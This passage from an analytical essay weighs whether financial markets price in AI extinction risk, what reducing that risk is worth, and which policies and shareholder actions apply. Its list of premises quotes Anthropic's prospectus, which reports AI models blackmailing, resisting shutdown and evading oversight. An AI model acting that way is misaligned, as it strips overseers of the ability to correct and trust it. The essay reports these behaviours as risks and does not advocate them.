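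Rates rose 1.08 percentage points over the year, almost exactly what a new 1% yearly risk of extinction would produce, and 1% a year for a decade comes to about 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. This is very probably a coincidence. In mid-August, before any of the September warnings, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade. He linked this to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, thinks the data on American saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the government's deficit instead. Either explanation accounts for higher rates without investors fearing extinction.

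Expectations about AI could also raise interest rates for reasons other than extinction risk. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a model without extinction, in which households expect AI to take over paid work and their share of the proceeds depends on how wealthy they are when it does. Their competition for wealth pushes interest rates up substantially beforehand.

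During the AI extinction scare in October, investors bought more bonds, as people do when they fear a weak economy. If they had expected everyone to die, they would have sold them. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, records that the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points to 5.10% on October 15, even though two inflation reports came in higher than expected.

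Current interest rates put a rough limit on how high a risk of extinction investors as a group believe in. If the whole gap between today's 2.92% and the long-run average reflected fear of extinction, the implied risk would be a little under 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years. Lenders who believed in a 70% risk within three years would ask for more than 50% a year, so hardly any investors can believe the risk is that high, or at least act on that belief.

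### Why investors might not act on the belief

Nobody can collect on a bet on extinction once it happens. An investor who spots an underpriced asset normally buys it and waits for others to notice. A hedge fund that expects extinction could bet against bonds, and a one-percentage-point rise in yields would cut the price of a ten-year bond by 8% or 9%. But the fund would profit only if other investors became frightened while there was still time to spend the money. If they stayed calm until the end, the fund would pay the cost of its bet every year and get nothing back.

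A private person has a better way to act on the belief: she can borrow and spend now, since she may not live to repay the loan. But banks limit how much she can borrow, and if she is wrong, she will be poorer in old age. Many people who believed in the danger would also rather protect their children or pay for safety research than spend the money on themselves.

Perhaps too few people hold the belief for prices to reflect it. If savers with 2% of the world's wealth expect a 1% yearly risk and everyone else ignores it, the average effect is about 0.02 percentage points, which is too small to notice among a normal day's price changes. In the LessWrong discussion of *AGI and the EMH*, people argued over whether traders think about the question at all, and one commenter suggested that their neglect could mean there is no profit in it. That seems right, and it makes calm markets much less reassuring,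 because investors have no reason to study a danger they can't profit from understanding.

Fear of harm from AI short of extinction could lower interest rates. A person who thinks AI may take her job, or kill many people but probably not her, has reason to save more. If someone is using bond prices to gauge fear of extinction, this extra saving would partly cancel the effect they are looking for.

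### Share prices after the September warnings

The first trading day after Jensen's interview and Dario Amodei's essay was Monday 14 September. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48% that day and the Nasdaq fell 0.56%.

A real fear of extinction should have lowered share prices far more. Suppose investors value a share at 25 times its yearly payout because they want a return 4 percentage points higher than the payout's growth rate. A permanent new extinction risk of 1% a year raises that gap to 5 points, so the share is worth 20 times its payout, a fall of 20%. By the same arithmetic, a drop of 0.48% matches a new yearly risk of about one in 5,000, even if fear of extinction caused the whole drop.

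Investors that morning were mainly responding to Amodei's call for slower AI development, and guessing which companies would lose money from it, rather than responding to the risk of extinction. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell by more than 3% and an index of chipmakers by almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all rose. Extinction would be as bad for Meta's shareholders as for Nvidia's, but a slowdown would be worse for Nvidia's, because Nvidia earns its money when other companies build data centres, and those companies save money when they stop. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the big technology companies could "digest what they have".

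There was other bad news that day. Oil was above $105 a barrel, the yield on 30-year government bonds had reached 5.38%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. Any of these could explain a fall of half a percent. *The AI Collapse Is Here* (Waters, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 had set a new record within about a month. Buyers at that price may have studied the warnings and rejected them, believed them but seen no way to profit, or not thought about them at all.

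## Deciding what follows for policy and for investors

A reader who puts the risk of extinction at only 1% still has reason to take it seriously, since people routinely pay for protection against smaller risks. Homeowners buy fire insurance, for example, though the chance that their house burns down in a given year is far below 1%.

### What removing a 1% risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), not to be confused with the investor Paul Tudor Jones, puts a dollar value on reducing the danger. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Such figures reflect what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one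 life on average.

If preventing one death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). The calculation includes only people alive today.

But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If spending barely lowers it, the sum worth paying shrinks in proportion:

| Risk left, starting from 1% | Worth per person | Most worth spending each year for ten years |
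|---|---|---|
| none | $100,000 | 11.8% of GDP |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | 5.9% |
| 0.9% | $10,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.99% | $1,000 | 0.12% |
| 1% | nothing | nothing |

Even a fall from 1% to 0.99% is worth about $340 billion to Americans as a group.

Charles Jones also built a model to find the best amount to spend on reducing the risk. In his central case, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part, the best amount is 7.2% a year, which lowers the risk only to 0.93%.

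These results don't fit the value that Jones himself puts on a life. Spending 15.8% of today's income for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000. In the less effective case, people would pay $61,000 for a benefit worth about $7,000. The March 2025 version of the model appears to weigh the benefit of ten years of spending against the loss of only one year's income. Correcting this makes the best amount to spend zero in both cases. The model already gives zero in a third of the simulations in which Jones varied the assumptions at random, and the correction would raise that share.

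The simple calculation still holds, because it doesn't depend on the model. But it requires knowing how much risk a given sum removes, and nobody has measured that. It seems unlikely that every useful measure costs a large part of GDP. Hiring a thousand inspectors at $500,000 a year each would cost about $15 per American over ten years, and would be worth it if it lowered the risk by 1.5 in a million.

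In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They advise against basing government policy on the interests of all future people, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

### What the speakers propose

Greg Jensen wants slower development, which addresses premises 1 and 4 because dangerous AI would arrive later and people would have longer to prepare. The delay would help only if they used the extra time. He also proposes making developers liable for crimes their AI commits, which would give labs a reason to look for unintended goals before release (premise 2) and to monitor their agents afterwards (premise 4).

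Liability is a weaker deterrent when a lab could cause more damage than it can pay for. If a lab worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the lab can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance might not close the gap. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

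Jensen's tax on machine labour is mainly about jobs. Eastmoney reports that he wants governments to tax AI's work much as they tax wages, based on the income it produces. Bridgewater turned this into a detailed plan, which Hedgeweek describes in *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*. A 35% tax on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give those shares to citizens.

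A tax like this would slow AI a little by making it more expensive. But if it covered only sales to customers, it would not apply to the AI systems that a lab uses for its own research, which are the main subject of Jaan Tallinn's warning. The shares could help against a gradual handover, because people would keep an income after losing their jobs. But they would also give every citizen a financial reason to oppose a slowdown.

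Two smaller items in Bridgewater's plan would do more to prevent extinction, because both would help people notice a problem in time. The firm wants government officials to interview lab employees regularly about the risks of new models. Jensen has also suggested extra scrutiny for companies that control more than about 5% of American or global computing capacity, similar to the supervision of banks whose failure would endanger the financial system.

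Tallinn's proposed halt to training targets premise 1 directly. The Express Tribune reports that he wants governments and researchers to use the time to develop stronger safeguards and study the risks of more advanced systems. But chips and research ideas would accumulate during the halt, so progress could jump when it ended. The rules would also have to define a "new" model, because a lab could otherwise keep retraining an old one.

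Paul Tudor Jones wants the American president to lead on regulation, including talks with China, according to Podcast Digest. An agreement with China would make it easier for both countries to slow down, so it bears on premise 4. He calls compulsory watermarks the most useful single rule, and would jail people who knowingly broke it three times. That rule might deter forgers, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction.

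| Measure | Premises | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development | 1, 4 | several lab heads support it, but want common rules |
| Developer liability for crimes by AI | 2, 4 | a proposal |
| Token tax and shares for citizens | 1, weakly | a proposal; Bridgewater has held informal talks with both US parties |
| Staff interviews, scrutiny of the largest companies | 4 | proposals |
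| Halt to training new models | 1 | no government has ordered one |
| US-China agreement | 4 | no published agreement that limits training |
| Compulsory watermarks | none | China has required labels since 2025; Jones's felony rule is a proposal |

The labs' support for slowing down has limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will adopt the rest of Dario Amodei's plan only if the whole industry does. He also identifies recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company told investors it would lose to rivals without it.

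### Objections to slowing down

A halt could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean six million more deaths. With more than eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points would save about the same number of lives on average. On these figures, a one-year halt would be worth it if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9%, but not if it lowered it only to 0.95%.

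In earlier work, Charles Jones found that people might reasonably accept quite large risks of extinction if AI also made them live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds to that model the possibilities of pausing to work on safety and of economic growth without advanced AI. Both weaken the case for taking a high risk, because society no longer has to choose between accepting that risk now and giving up the gains for ever.

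He has since become more worried. In a Stanford podcast published by McDowell (2026), he compares the economy to a chain. Strengthening 17 of its 20 links does little while the other three stay weak, so the benefits of AI may take decades to arrive in full. Breaking one link, such as the electricity grid, ruins the chain at once. If he is right, a short delay does less harm than the optimists think. But cures for particular diseases could still come early, and if a delay held them back, some patients could die waiting.

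Some people fear that an AI slowdown would severely damage the economy, because building data centres accounts for so much recent growth. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that the workers and money now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. That is true over several years, but electricians can change jobs faster than owners can find another use for heavily indebted data centres.

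The harder problem is that rivals may not stop, which makes a halt in one country a weak policy. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, whether American labs will keep their guardrails as they face more competition from open Chinese models. Foreign competition is less of a problem for liability rules and interviews with staff, because they can improve safety at American labs without stopping them, and a government can introduce them without other countries' agreement.

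Rules can also concentrate power. A halt would preserve the current ranking of labs, and officials who decide who may train a model could favour their friends. Bridgewater would put the heaviest supervision on the largest companies, which it thinks may soon control a dangerous share of the world's computing capacity. The 5% threshold would need careful drafting because labs rent many of their chips, and a rule that looked only at ownership would count those chips against the companies that own them rather than the labs that use them.

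Enforcement is weak wherever inspectors depend on how a model behaves in tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects it may become harder to measure how aligned its models are. Inspectors can count chips and read training records without trusting the model, so a limit on training is easier to enforce than a rule that models must be safe.

### What investors can hedge

A hedge is a purchase that pays out when something bad happens. An investor with $100,000 in chipmakers' shares might pay $3,000 a year for the right to sell them at 20% below today's price. If a government halted AI training and the shares lost half their value, she would lose $23,000 instead of $50,000. She could also own companies that might save money in a slowdown, such as some of the big technology firms.

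The same method covers accidents less well. If an AI botnet closed the stock exchange for a month or bankrupted whoever sold her the options, she might not get paid when she needed the money. Cash in several banks would help more. In a disaster that killed a large part of humanity, even a valid contract might be worthless. Extinction can't be hedged, because nobody would be left to collect.

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to name investments that would profit from their forecasts. Yglesias replies that most of the advice he has received from worried people was optimistic, such as buying Nvidia shares or options that pay out if the whole stock market soars. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, and for an investor that matters more than the chance that it kills everyone.

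Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of extinction, a 60% chance that AI shares double and a 30% chance that they halve. Money is useless to her if humanity goes extinct. If it survives, the shares double two times in three, for an average gain of 50%. If she raised her probability of extinction to 50% and kept the other two in the same proportion, the average gain if humanity survives would still be 50%. Her fear of extinction is therefore a reason to save less, but not to prefer other shares.

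### What Anthropic told its investors

The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. This is blunter than the website The State of AI had expected. It thought Anthropic's lawyers would describe the danger in ordinary business terms, such as liability and damage to the company's reputation, because securities law is written on the assumption that the worst outcome is losing money.

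Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. By the count in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, they run to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length alone proves little, but several of the disclosures match the premises:

- On premise 1, models increasingly do the company's research, including its safety research.
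- On premise 2, models could behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) quotes.
- On premise 3, AI models, including Anthropic's own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown.
- On premise 4, models have become better at getting round oversight, and may do more work than human reviewers can check.

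The prospectus also repeats Anthropic's earlier finding that its four hacking incidents showed no goal beyond the exercise.

Mowshowitz finds the prospectus too mild because it mentions extinction only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem. An investor will also notice that the quoted warnings often use "could" and "may". Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but "could" would be just as accurate if the chance were one in a million.

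### What a worried shareholder can do

Selling her shares keeps her from profiting from something she thinks is dangerous, but it does almost nothing to the company, because the buyer pays her and the lab's bank balance stays the same. If very many people sold, the share price would fall, and the lab would find it harder to raise money and to reward staff with stock. Anthropic is well protected against trouble raising money because, by Mowshowitz's reading, it had $131 billion on hand even before the offering. Refusing to buy new shares from a lab that is short of cash would achieve more.

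Voting achieves even less at Anthropic. Each ordinary share carries one vote, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters. That company could defeat Tallinn's halt even if every other shareholder voted for it.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, exists to protect the company's mission, and its five trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance. They elect three of the seven directors. Shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't direct everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board.

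Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh humanity's long-term benefit alongside profit. This lets them turn down money for the sake of safety, but leaves them wide discretion over when. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together hold at least $2 million of a listed company's stock can sue if directors fail to weigh both, though courts give directors a lot of leeway. Shareholders may find it more useful to ask questions than to sue. Gadinis expects the company to reveal much more now that investors can press it for answers. A shareholder could ask, for example, how much of Anthropic's safety research Claude now does.

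Paying for safety work is the most promising of the three, because a gift can have an effect even if no other shareholder joins in. A few hundred thousand dollars can employ an independent researcher for a year. The field may soon have plenty of money from the labs themselves. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that the company will set aside at least 5% of its shares for a fund with a public purpose. But the value of those gifts depends on Anthropic's share price, which would probably fall if research found that training should stop. A donor who has sold her AI shares can pay for the outside tests and investigations that a lab's owners would least like to see. If she kept the shares to give more later, she would have the same conflict of interest, and the money might come too late if Tallinn is right about the next few years.
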